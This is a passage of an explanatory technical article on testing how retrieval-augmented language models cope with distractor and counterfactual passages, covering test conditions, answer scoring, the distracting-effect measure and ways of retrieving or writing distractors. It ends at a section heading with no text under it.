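# Measuring how retrieval-augmented language models handle distractor passages

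## What a distractor test measures

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to a language model to use in answering a question. The passages can contain facts that are newer or more specialised than the model's training data, but the search often returns text that shares a subject with the question and does not contain the answer. A distractor test measures how such text affects the system. The tester starts from questions with a known supporting passage, adds passages that look relevant but do not answer the question, and checks whether the system still finds the supporting passage and still answers from it.

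### One question through the pipeline

A RAG system has three main parts. The corpus is the document collection, cut into passages. The retriever ranks those passages by their estimated relevance to the question, and some systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the top results. The generator is the language model that reads the top passages and writes the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) describes a small RAG system. An embedding model converts the question and each passage into a list of 384 numbers. The retriever scores each passage by cosine similarity, which measures how close its list is in direction to the question's when both are treated as vectors. The three highest-scoring passages then go into the prompt of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with an instruction to answer only from them.

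Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, write the process as one formula:

$$p(y \mid q) = p(y \mid d, q)\,p(d \mid q)$$

The retriever supplies the factor p(d | q) and the generator supplies p(y | d, q), where q is the question, d the set of retrieved passages and y the answer. A retriever normally returns the same top passages for the same question, so it contributes only the choice of passages in d. In a distractor test, the researcher changes d and records how y changes.

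*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) includes the question "What movie has the song On the Road Again?" The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The gold passage, the one labelled as containing the evidence, comes from the Wikipedia article on Willie Nelson's song and recounts how the film's executive producer approached Nelson for a soundtrack song. A language model wrote the distractor, titled "Classic Songs in Films", for the experiment. The passage links the song to the 1980 film *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but only as a popular misconception. The researchers gave both passages, gold first, to Falcon-3-3B, a three-billion-parameter model. A passage's distracting effect is the probability that a model answers instead of abstaining when shown only that passage, and this distractor had the highest possible value for Falcon-3-3B. The model answered "Smokey and the Bandit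 II", but it answered correctly when the researchers replaced the distractor with a milder one about other Nelson songs in other films.

### Three questions inside one accuracy figure

An accuracy figure would count Falcon's wrong answer as one error without showing its cause. Accuracy does not separate whether the retriever found the evidence, whether the generator used it, and whether the answer is right. Here the evidence was in the prompt and the generator did not use it, but the same wrong answer could have occurred because the retriever missed the gold passage. A right answer is ambiguous too. "On the Road Again" is a famous song, and a model could name the film from parametric knowledge, which is what it knows from training, without using any retrieved passage.

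Fasolino compared a model's answers with and without retrieved passages, using 37 distinct questions and 147 runs per condition. The model was right in 83.7% of runs with no passages and in 77.6% with the passages its retriever normally fetched. With three true but off-topic passages it was never right, because it abstained every time, declining to answer since the passages did not contain the answer. Asked about Colin Kaepernick's team, the model wrote "San Francisco 49ers" with no passages and "Not enough information" with retrieved ones. The study covers one compressed model and well-known subjects, and the runs without passages needed a different instruction, so the six-point gap between the first two scores is rough. The zero score is due as much to the instruction to answer only from the passages as to the passages themselves, which is a good reason to publish the prompt with any score.

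Even when the retriever finds the evidence, the generator may not receive it, because many systems select or trim passages to fit a length limit. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examined cases in which the retriever had placed all the gold passages in its top five. In 27% of them, the system dropped the answer text while packing the prompt. A retrieval score computed before packing would still count those cases as successes.

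The hardest of the three to check is whether the generator used the evidence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) requires the model to return its answer with the numbers of the lines that support it. A joint score counts only the cases in which the answer matches and the model lists every gold line. This excludes correct answers given without their supporting lines, but a model may list the right lines and still have drawn its answer from somewhere else.

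### Random passages, distractors and counterfactual passages

"Irrelevant" covers several kinds of text. A random passage is drawn from the corpus without regard to the question. For the Nelson question, it might be a Wikipedia paragraph on the airbags of the Porsche 944 Turbo. A distractor is on a similar subject to the question but does not support the correct answer, like the passage about the *Smokey and the Bandit II* misconception. A counterfactual passage asserts a wrong answer and so contradicts the gold passage. For example, the Wikipedia text would become counterfactual if "Honeysuckle Rose" were replaced with "Smokey and the Bandit II". Fasolino makes such swaps with fixed rules, turning "Paris, France" into "Madrid, Spain". Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) edited in the wrong facts by hand for *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

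Distractors and counterfactual passages call for different answers. When the prompt holds the gold passage plus distractors or random passages, *Honeysuckle Rose* remains the only supported answer. A counterfactual passage adds a claim that contradicts the gold passage, so the desired response depends on the instructions. Chen and colleagues want the model to report that the documents contain factual errors, while Park and Lee want it to answer "conflict". A test that mixes counterfactual passages with distractors partly measures how a model chooses between sources that disagree, which is a different ability from recognising which source is relevant to the question.

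Real passages are not always clearly either distractors or counterfactual passages. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* story would become a counterfactual passage without the few words that mark it as mistaken. *MIRAGE* (Park, Moon et al., 2025) illustrates vulnerability to noise with a question about the release date of the cartoon *The Adventures of Kid Danger*. The gold passage dates the premiere to January 19, 2018, and the "noise" passage dates the start of the series to January 15. The model that gave the dates from the noise passage was arguably facing a conflict between sources, though the benchmark counts the error as vulnerability to noise.

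Distractors can also do more harm than random passages. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that, with the gold passage always present, retrieved distractors lowered scores on a long-context question set more than the same number of random passages did, and that the gap widened as the number grew. In *More Documents, Same Length* (2025), the larger models even improved as the number of random Wikipedia paragraphs rose. However, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, found that random text sharply cut the accuracy of Llama-2-13B on all five of their question sets when a random passage replaced the evidence instead of appearing alongside it.

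### The three test conditions

Park and colleagues test the model on each question under three conditions. In the no-context condition, which they call "base", the model gets only the question, so a right answer must come from parametric knowledge or a lucky guess. In the gold-only condition, which they call "oracle", it gets only the gold passage, which tests whether it can find the answer in the evidence without distractors. In the mixed condition, it gets the gold passage and distractors together, five passages in all in their benchmark. The drop from gold-only to mixed shows how much the added passages hurt performance, and a smaller drop means greater noise robustness.

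Testing a model with no context, with the gold passage alone, and with the gold passage mixed with distractors distinguishes cases that look the same in a single run. If the model answers *Honeysuckle Rose* in all three conditions, the results don't show whether it read the passage. If it fails with no context, succeeds with the gold passage and fails again in the mixed condition, the added text probably caused the second failure. Because a mixed prompt is also longer than a gold-only one, a version with random passages of the same length helps to separate the effect of the distractors' content from the effect of length.

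Park and colleagues treat no-context accuracy as the floor and gold-only accuracy as the ceiling, and every system they tested fell between the two, partly because they had removed questions that a Llama model could answer without a passage. In Fasolino's experiment, the questions were easy to answer from memory, and the no-context score was higher than the score with retrieved passages. Other researchers lower the floor by choosing material that the models are unlikely to have seen. Chen and colleagues wrote their questions from the latest news articles. The models in *More Documents, Same Length* scored only about 0.02 without passages, on a scale from 0 to 1.

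Retrieval can also make a model get a question wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. Yoran and colleagues give the example of a question about who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital*. Llama-2-13B answered correctly with no passage, but incorrectly when given one about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character named Cooper Barrett. The paper defines a retrieval-robust model as one whose performance improves with relevant passages and is not hurt by irrelevant ones.

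A prompt with distractors and no gold passage tests whether a model abstains. Amiraz and colleagues instruct the model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" in that situation. A high abstention rate means little unless the test also measures how often the model abstains when the answer is present. Park and Lee measured both on questions from the Natural Questions set. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, a Gemma model correctly replied "unanswerable" 52% of the time and a Llama 2 model about 3%. But Gemma gave the same reply to 29% of the questions whose passages did contain the answer, compared with 0.7% for Llama 2, so much of Gemma's apparent caution was a general tendency to decline.

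### Deciding whether an answer is right

The simplest way to score an answer is to compare strings. If the reference answer is "Honeysuckle Rose", strict exact match rejects "the film is Honeysuckle Rose". Many question-answering benchmarks also report F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. For the answer "film Honeysuckle Rose", two of the three words are correct (precision 2/3) and both reference words are present (recall 1), so F1 is 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. Because chat models tend to reply in sentences, Amiraz and colleagues, like Park and Lee, accept any output that contains the reference answer as a substring. Chen and colleagues do the same but call it exact matching.

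In a distractor test, substring matching can give full marks to a model that mentions the correct answer only to reject it, as in "Smokey and the Bandit II, not Honeysuckle Rose". Fasolino encountered this problem with answers such as "Madrid, not Paris" and changed the rule so that the keyword counts only when it appears outside a negation. String matching also rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, such as a date in another format.

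The alternative is a judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the system's output and decides whether the output is correct. The judge's prompt in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) accepts any wording with the same meaning, requires the year, month and day of a date to be consistent with the reference, and puts abstentions in a separate category. Plain string matching does not distinguish abstentions from wrong answers. A judge also makes errors, and they are harder to see when it is too similar to the system under test. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as both judge and generator, and lists this as a limitation.

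### How the test developed

Distractor tests predate RAG. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of each paragraph in SQuAD, a set of questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs. The correct answer to one question, about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, was John Elway. After the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading system answered "Jeff Dean". The added sentence could not contradict the correct answer, a requirement that also distinguishes distractors from counterfactual passages today. Average F1 across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. This is a worst-case figure, because the procedure tried up to five sentences per question and kept the most damaging one. With one sentence picked at random, the models lost less, and human readers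 lost only 3.4 points.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) uses whole passages as distractors instead of added sentences. Each question requires facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In the "distractor setting", the researchers shuffled these two among eight others, which they found by searching Wikipedia for the question using tf-idf, a measure of word overlap. Their baseline model reached an F1 of 63.58 with only the two needed paragraphs and 58.28 with the distractors added. In a second setting, the system had to search all of Wikipedia itself, and F1 fell to 34.36, which the researchers attributed mostly to retrieval. They also asked the model to identify the supporting sentences. Its answer matched exactly 44% of the time, but the answer and supporting sentences were both exactly right only 12% of the time.

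A distractor setting can easily be a weaker test than it looks. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) later showed that a model reading one paragraph at a time scored 67.08 F1 in the same setting, about as well as the best systems of the time. Most of the questions did not require combining two paragraphs.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, applied the idea to large language models using grade-school arithmetic. They added one irrelevant sentence to each problem. For example, one problem compared the ages of Jessica and Claire and asked for Jessica's, and the added sentence gave a fact about the age of Claire's father. Of the problems the models originally solved, they still solved no more than 18% regardless of which irrelevant sentence was added. The models, Codex and GPT-3.5, have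 long been superseded. The test also involved no retrieval, and each problem was short enough to read whole.

Chen and colleagues built the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB) around four abilities that they say RAG requires: noise robustness, negative rejection (their term for abstention), information integration across several documents, and counterfactual robustness. Their "noisy documents" are distractors in the sense used here, such as reports on the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature when the question is about the 2022 prize. ChatGPT's accuracy on the English questions fell from 96% with no noisy documents to 76% when four-fifths of the supplied documents were noisy.

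Noise robustness has since become a common term. "Context discrimination", also used in this literature, is the ability to pick out the evidence from a set that includes distractors, and it has no agreed formula. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) use the phrase in *InfoMem* as the title of one synthetic experiment. They had a language model write two versions of a supporting passage from SQuAD with the key facts replaced, then measured how highly various scoring methods ranked the original among the three. They used mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, so random ordering would score about 0.61. Their method reached 0.977, but it needs the correct answer as an input, and the altered passages are closer to counterfactual passages than to distractors. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a deployed retriever or generator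 can ignore a distractor.

An established metric name can refer to two different formulas. The biomedical benchmark defines contextual precision as the fraction of retrieved passages that are relevant. *ragR* (2026), a package for the R programming language, computes context precision from the ranks of the useful passages, so passages ranked below the last useful one don't affect the score. If a retriever returns the *Honeysuckle Rose* passage first and four distractors after it, the score is 0.2 by the benchmark's definition and 1 by the package's.

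## Choosing or writing the distractor passages

To build the mixed condition, a tester needs passages that do not contain the answer. The tester can sample them from the corpus at random, search the corpus for them, or have a language model write them. The source makes a large difference to the score. Amiraz and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B five passages for each of a set of questions from Natural Questions and looked at the cases where at least one passage held the answer. The model was right 63.6% of the time when the passages were the top five results from a retriever and reranker, and 47.9% of the time when they were one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones the researchers could obtain. Some of that gap may arise because the top results sometimes held the answer more than once.

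### Passages from the corpus

Random passages are the easiest to obtain and the least likely to contain the answer by accident. The tester can sample the whole corpus or use passages that belong to other questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used passages from other questions in *Magic Mushroom*, a benchmark built on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and found them the least harmful of the four kinds of noise they tested. Researchers disagree on whether random passages can even raise accuracy, and *The Powerless Noise* (2026) re-examines the claim that they can. Random text is a poor substitute for the related but unhelpful passages that a search returns, and is best used as a control for prompt length.

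A fair comparison between kinds of passage keeps everything else equal. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) does this with 500 trivia questions. Every pool combines up to five evidence passages with five injected ones. In one condition the injected passages are evidence for other questions, and in the other a model wrote them to support a plausible wrong answer. The researchers shuffled each pool once and gave every system the same order.

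Distractors usually come from the retriever itself. The tester runs the question through it, discards the passages that contain or imply the correct answer, and keeps the highest-ranked of the rest. A deployed system would send these same passages to its generator, so the test resembles real use. Amiraz and colleagues searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with an embedding model and found that the average distracting effect of irrelevant results decreased down the ranking. Reranking the top 20 results increased the average distracting effect among the top five. The researchers' explanation is that irrelevant passages rank highly because they resemble relevant ones, and this resemblance also misleads the generator. A passage that a second model also ranks highly probably resembles a relevant one even more closely.

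*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern across four search pipelines (word matching and embedding search, each with and without a reranker). The pipelines that found more relevant passages also returned more distracting ones. With embedding search, over 60% of the questions had at least one irrelevant passage in the top ten with a distracting effect above 0.8. The researchers conclude that retrievers return accuracy-degrading passages for more than 60% of questions. That is stronger than the count supports, because a passage that draws an answer when the model sees it alone may do no harm beside the gold passage. Still, distractors from a weak retriever make an easier test than those from a strong one.

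### Steering the search away from the answer

Ordinary search does not always return a good distractor. For some questions nearly everything near the top contains the answer. Amiraz and colleagues therefore tried what they call answer-skewed retrieval, which looks for passages close to the question and far from its answer. An embedding retriever turns the question q into a vector E_Q(q) and each passage into a vector of the same length using a second function, E_D. The researchers left the passage vectors alone, embedded the correct answer a as if it were a passage, and subtracted it from the question:

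$$E^{\text{sub}}(q, a) = E_Q(q) - \lambda E_D(a)$$

The number λ sets how strongly the search penalizes passages similar to the answer. If the retriever scores passages by inner product, a passage's new score is its old score minus λ times its similarity to the answer.

Invented numbers for the Willie Nelson question illustrate the effect. Suppose a passage on the making of *Honeysuckle Rose*, which contains the answer, has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and 0.50 to the answer. A passage on Nelson's other film songs has 0.65 and 0.30, and a passage on road safety has 0.25 and 0.05. With λ = 0.5 the scores are 0.55, 0.50 and 0.225, so the passage with the answer still ranks first. With λ = 1 they are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.20, and the passage on Nelson's other songs ranks first. With λ = 2 they are −0.20, 0.05 and 0.15, and the road safety passage ranks first.

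The researchers saw the same pattern on 700 validation questions. At λ = 0.5 the search returned almost the same passages as ordinary retrieval. At λ = 2 it drifted off the subject, and the average distracting effect was only 0.08. They settled on λ = 1. They also tried a gentler formula that removes only the part of the question's vector that points in the answer's direction. If u is the answer's vector E_D(a) rescaled to length 1, the formula is

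$$E^{\text{proj}} = E_Q(q) - \lambda \, (u \cdot E_Q(q)) \, u$$

At λ = 2 this version kept a somewhat higher average of 0.19, but the two otherwise gave similar results. The researchers chose plain subtraction because it more often produced a passage that no other method matched. Answer-skewed retrieval still gave passages that were less distracting on average than those from ordinary retrieval, so its use is to add variety to a set.

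### Passages written by a language model

Some corpora contain no distractors. A company's manual, for example, may discuss a subject in only one document, so a search for near misses returns text about something else. Amiraz and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write passages of four types. Each prompt contained the question, the correct answer, two worked examples and an instruction to leave the correct answer out of the passage. One of the examples in every prompt used the question of which city has the Petronas Twin Towers (Kuala Lumpur).

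| Type | What the passage does | Example for the Petronas question |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Discusses the subject, then moves to a similar entity | Tickets for the towers are on sale through an agency with offices in Rome |
| Hypothetical | Describes a past or imagined situation with a different answer | Planners considered Petaling Jaya as a site |
| Negation | Gives a wrong answer and marks it as wrong | Petaling Jaya is a lively city, although the towers are not there |
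| Modal statement | Gives a wrong answer as a guess | Selena Gomez, unsure, guesses Petaling Jaya on a quiz |

The types overlap in practice. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage came from the modal prompt, but it flatly describes the connection as a misconception, so it reads like a negation. Of the four types, modal statements were on average the most distracting for Llama-3.1-8B and related-topic passages the least. This may be because a modal statement gives a candidate answer to the question, while a related-topic passage only mentions an entity of the same sort.

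Written passages must not change the right answer. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) uses a prompt for a long document that makes a problem harder but contains nothing that would make a different answer correct. This rule is harder to follow with hypothetical passages, because a statement about the past can be mistaken for one about the present. For example, a passage that gives an old estimate of the Amazon's length without the date becomes a counterfactual passage.

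### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Passages from all these sources vary in how much they mislead, so a tester needs a way to compare them. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is

$$DE_q(p) = 1 - p^{\text{LLM}}(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

Amiraz and colleagues compute a passage's distracting effect from a prompt that contains the passage, the question and instructions. The instructions tell the model to use only the documents it is given and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if it abstains. The researchers place "NO-RESPONSE" where the answer would go and subtract the probability the model assigns to its first token, or word fragment, from 1. A probability of 0.957 therefore gives a distracting effect of 0.043. The calculation takes little compute because the model processes the prompt once and generates no text.

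The researchers considered two other measures. One compares the model's answers with and without the passage, and the other adds a relevant passage and checks whether the distractor changes the response. They preferred their own because it needs no second passage or costly reference model and always falls between 0 and 1. However, it requires the model's output probabilities. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the measure and lists this requirement as a limitation, since commercial services that return only text do not provide them. A tester of such a service could repeat the prompt many times and count the abstentions, but this would cost more.

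Scores tend to fall near the ends of the scale. Amiraz and colleagues call a passage a weak distractor if it scores below 0.2 and a hard one if it scores above 0.8. Those two ranges cover 72% of the probability mass for Llama-3.1-8B and about 90% for the Qwen models.

The researchers used this measure to compare eight ways of obtaining one passage per question. Four were ordinary and answer-skewed retrieval, each with and without reranking, and the other four were the written types. Ordinary retrieval with reranking supplied the most distracting passage for more questions than any other method, but for about 48% of the questions another method's passage was more distracting. That figure comes from Llama-3.1-8B on four question sets, and the researchers report similar trends for other models.

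*Beyond Relevance*, a short version of the study by Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, breaks down the results for Natural Questions. Reranked retrieval had the top score for 49.9% of the questions but was alone at the top for only 5.5%, compared with 10.4% for negation passages and 10.0% for modal statements. Many of the ties probably arise because the retrieval methods return the same passage. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of using several methods, because the researchers count any lead of 0.01 or more as a win and the best of eight attempts will usually beat any single one. It still shows that a set drawn from search alone would miss some of the passages that mislead a model most.

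### What hard distractors do to accuracy

A passage that elicits an answer when shown alone might be harmless alongside the gold passage. To check, Amiraz and colleagues asked models questions from Natural Questions with the gold passage alone, with one weak distractor added, and with one hard distractor added. They ran each two-passage prompt with the passages in both orders and averaged the results.

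| Model | Gold only | Gold + weak | Gold + hard | Points lost, gold only to gold + hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |

With the hard distractor, Llama-3.2-3B lost 11.1 points and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B lost 5.9. The weak column works as a control because it also adds one passage to the prompt. Compared with that control, the hard distractor lowered the smaller model's result by 7.9 points and the larger model's by 4.9. This is good evidence that the score captures something about a passage's content that matters when the supporting evidence is also in the prompt.

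Trappolini and colleagues repeated the comparison with one relevant passage and four distractors, either all weak or all hard. All six models they tested were less accurate with the hard set, by 5.1 to 9.1 points. Llama-3.3-70B scored 90.3% with the weak set and 83.5% with the hard set. Standard retrieval metrics would give the two sets identical scores, because both contain one relevant passage in the same position and four irrelevant ones.

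Four hard distractors therefore did far less than four times the damage of one. The two experiments judge answers differently, so the comparison is loose, but *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found a similar pattern. It keeps the prompt length fixed and varies the share of distractors that are hard, filling the rest with easy or random passages. Its "drop ratio" is the fraction of the total performance loss that occurs within the first 10% of hard distractors, and for most models and datasets that first 10% causes a disproportionate share of the loss. Testers comparing models may therefore learn more from trying several small numbers of hard distractors than from filling the prompt with them.

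### Whether distraction belongs to the passage

Amiraz and colleagues argue that the distracting effect is intrinsic to a passage and depends little on the model. If so, a tester could score a set of distractors once and reuse it for every system. As evidence, they report that rankings of passages were similar across models from three families with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The Spearman correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings match perfectly, ranged from 0.47 to 0.76.

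Those correlations show that the models tend to agree, but with plenty of room for disagreement. They don't show whether a passage distracts two models to the same degree. If one model's scores were half of another's, the correlation would still be 1, although the first model would be far less distractible. In the running example, the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage scored 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.44 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.38 for Falcon-3-7B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. By the researchers' cut-offs, it is a hard distractor for the three smallest models and a weak one for the largest.

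Other passages in the study affect models more uniformly. One question asks when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the answer is April 2005. A retrieved passage about a later run of newly dubbed episodes, starting in September 2007, scored 1.00 for all seven models. The *Smokey* passage includes a warning that its claim is false, and larger models apparently make better use of it. The *One Piece* passage gives a true date for a closely related event, with no warning, so a model has to recognize that these episodes were not the first to air. Some passages may distract nearly any current reader model, while the effect of others depends on the model's reading skill.

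A distractor's effect also depends on its position and on the other passages retrieved with it. Cuconasu and colleagues moved one hard distractor through a list of weak ones and calculated the distracting effect of the whole list for Qwen-2.5-7B. The effect was 36–44% with the hard distractor at the beginning or end and 28–34% with it in the middle. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) defines a distracting passage by its influence within the retrieved set, even if the passage would lead to the right answer on its own. The single-passage score cannot detect that kind of interference because Amiraz and colleagues exclude relevant passages from the calculation.

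When a test compares several models, distractors selected because they misled model A will tend to be harder for A than for B, which biases the comparison. The tester can instead score candidates on every model in the comparison, or on a few models outside it, and keep the passages that score high on all of them. Selecting the hardest passages for each model separately gives a worst-case figure for each one, like Jia and Liang's procedure of keeping the most damaging of several added sentences.

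### Right answers from memory

The distracting effect counts any answer, even a correct one, as a failure to abstain. A model that is given the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage and correctly answers "Honeysuckle Rose" from memory gets the same score as a model that answers "Smokey and the Bandit II". For well-known facts, the measure could therefore record correct recall as distraction.

Amiraz and colleagues reply that they interpret the score only as a ranking of passages for the same question. If a model tends to answer a certain question from memory, it will do so whichever passage it sees, so all the scores for that question rise together and their order stays the same. This is a fair defence of rankings within a question, but it has two gaps. A passage about Willie Nelson's film songs may make the model more likely to recall the answer than a passage about country music in general,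 so the scores would not rise together. And if memory pushes every score to nearly 1, the scores can no longer rank the passages.

The reply also does not cover every use of the score. The researchers apply the cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 to all questions alike, and their averages by rank combine scores from different questions. For these uses, the accuracy results support their case. If high scores mostly reflected memory, hard distractors would cluster on questions the model already knew, and accuracy with the gold passage should have been high in the hard condition, but it was lowest there. Memory may inflate individual scores, but it does not seem to explain the overall pattern.

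Models that ignore the instruction to abstain cause a related problem. Falcon-3-3B often answered regardless of what the passage said, and its scores clustered near the maximum, which the researchers attribute to its ignoring the instruction. The milder passage about other Nelson songs still scored only 0.34 for this model, so its score of 1.00 on the *Smokey* passage was not purely a failure to abstain. As a precaution, testers can generate answers for the high-scoring passages and read them. A wrong answer taken from the passage is clear evidence of distraction, while a correct one suggests that the model answered from memory or that the passage is a false negative. A false negative is a passage that the tester treats as irrelevant although it answers the question.

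Answering from memory is useful in a general assistant but undesirable in a system that must answer only from its documents. In a later experiment, the same researchers trained Llama models on prompts full of hard distractors and scored them on questions for which no passage held the answer. The score gave credit for correct answers from memory, which the distracting effect penalises. After training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 32.0% of such questions from Natural Questions correctly, up from 12.8%. Training on ordinary retrieved passages raised the figure to 21.0%.

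### How the noise taxonomies divide the field

Other benchmarks sort noisy passages into named kinds, but the names conflict. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds NoiserBench around seven kinds of noise, while Magic Mushroom (Zhang and colleagues) uses four. The table below compares them.

| Kind of text | NoiserBench | Magic Mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic passage | Semantic noise | Irrelevant noise |
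| Distractor | Supportive noise | Inconsequential noise |
| Counterfactual passage | Counterfactual noise | Distracting noise, and part of low-quality noise |
| Damaged or uninformative text | Orthographic, datatype and illegal-sentence noise | The rest of low-quality noise |
| Question with a false premise | Prior noise | No equivalent |

The most confusing entry is Magic Mushroom's "distracting noise", which the researchers make by replacing the key entities in the gold passage with wrong ones, so that it contradicts the gold passage. The benchmark's "inconsequential noise" is its closest match to a distractor in the usual sense. To make it, the researchers take paragraphs from either side of the gold passage on its Wikipedia page and ask GPT-4 to confirm that each is accurate and does not reveal the answer. This is an easy way to get text on exactly the right subject, but it draws on only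 one page.

NoiserBench takes its supportive noise from search results and uses ChatGPT to write evidence for made-up answers as counterfactual noise. Datatype noise inserts web links or code into a passage, orthographic noise adds spelling errors, and illegal-sentence noise is a string of random words. Prior noise is a fault in the question, such as asking who hosted a World Cup that never took place, so it doesn't help with choosing passages.

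In NoiserBench, counterfactual passages lowered scores far more than supportive noise did, and these are the two kinds that matter most here. Llama-3-8B scored 86.6% with the gold passage alone, averaged over seven question sets. Adding counterfactual passages cut this to 45.6%, below the 51.6% it scored with no passage. Adding supportive noise cut it by only 1.2 points. Qwen2-7B lost 52.5 points with counterfactual passages and 2.8 with supportive noise. Off-topic passages and strings of random words slightly raised both models' average scores, which is why Wu and colleagues call those kinds "beneficial".

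Two differences between the tests may explain why supportive noise caused only a small loss, while Amiraz and colleagues measured drops of 6 to 11 points. NoiserBench does not select its supportive passages for being misleading, and weak distractors also lowered the scores of most models in the table above by 0.5 to 4.4 points. NoiserBench's multiple-choice format, which offers the right answer, two wrong ones and "Uncertain", probably matters too. It makes scoring easy but hides some of the errors that distractors cause, because a model misled into "Smokey and the Bandit II" could not give that answer unless it was among the options.

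Zhang and colleagues also found counterfactual passages the most harmful, though one of their illustrations is weak. They report that when only a tenth of the documents were counterfactual, correctness fell to 40.56% for Llama-3.1-8B combined with SKR, a method intended to reduce the influence of noise. But the same combination scored only 41.5% with no noise. The point where performance starts to fall sharply is better evidence. With all four kinds of noise mixed, this happens once more than half of the documents are noise, compared with around 90% for a single kind other than counterfactual.

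The mix of noise in the context can matter as much as the amount. Zhang and colleagues built four scenarios from estimates of how noise is distributed in different subject areas. In two of them 30% of the documents were gold, yet Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.8% in one and 75.2% in the other. Readers therefore need to know the mix of noise, as well as its share of the context, to interpret a score.

It is less clear how closely any of these mixtures matches real search results. *ARMOR* (2026) sorts the top three results of an embedding retriever on three sets of multi-step questions into golden, inconsequential and irrelevant, and finds a substantial share in the last two groups. That scheme has no category for passages that contradict the gold passage, so it doesn't estimate how often a test should include them. *NOVA* (2026) divides the related passages more finely. For the Nelson question, an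 entity-relevant passage would give facts about Nelson, a relationship-relevant one would describe other singers writing songs for other films, and a theme-relevant one would cover country music in cinema. A tester can use these three types as a checklist, since a search engine's top-ranked passages may all be about Nelson.

### Refining written distractors by critique

A language model's first attempt at a distractor is often too easy to dismiss or accidentally correct. In *PRISMRAG*, Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) handle this with a loop in which a model writes a distractor, a critic scores it, and the model tries again using the criticism. They use the distractors to train models, but the method would work equally well for building a test.

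The writer starts from the question, its answer and the gold passage, and picks out the names, places and dates on which the answer depends. It then rewrites the question in a vaguer form that both the gold passage and the planned distractor could answer. Finally, it changes the chosen details to produce a new passage of similar length and style. In one example, the question is whom the Washington Commanders are playing today, January 9, 2025, and the gold passage lists a game that day against the San Francisco 49ers. The vaguer question leaves out "today", and the distractor lists a game against the New Orleans Saints on January 10.

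This passage is a distractor because the writer changed the date as well as the opponent. Changing only the opponent would have made it contradict the gold passage. Jia and Liang's invented "Champ Bowl" avoids a contradiction in the same way.

The critic gives three scores from 1 to 5. Relevance measures how well the passage fits the question, apart from the one or two details that should rule it out. Distraction measures whether the passage, read alone, would lead to a fully different answer. Format measures whether its length, line breaks and tables match the original, because a reader could otherwise spot the fake by its format. This score addresses a weakness of the written passages in the Amiraz study, whose prompts specify three or four sentences under a short title regardless of the gold passage's format. The loop stops when the passage scores 4 or higher, or after five rounds, and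 the researchers discard passages that never reach 4.

Evidence that the refined passages work is indirect, because Kachuee and colleagues did not compare them with unrefined ones. They trained Llama-3.1-70B on 2,589 examples with refined distractors and a larger set of reasoning examples, then tested it on web-search questions. Its factuality score, the share of accurate answers minus the share of hallucinated ones, was 39.2%. Their table lists 37.0% for training without the distractor examples, but the accuracy and hallucination figures in that row give 36.1%. The benefit is therefore two or three points. The researchers also warn that synthetic distractors may not capture the variety of real ones.

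The critic assesses whether a passage ought to mislead a careful reader, and its written comments identify what to fix. The distracting effect measures how a passage affects a particular model, but doesn't explain why. A tester can use the critic to produce candidates and then compute the distracting effect on the models under test, to find passages that the critic rated as deceptive but that mislead none of those models.

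## Checking that the distractors are irrelevant

A passage that answers the question has a high distracting effect, because a model that reads it will not abstain. A tester who keeps the hardest distractors will therefore also keep any false negatives (candidates that do answer the question) unless a check removes them first.

### What a false negative does to the score

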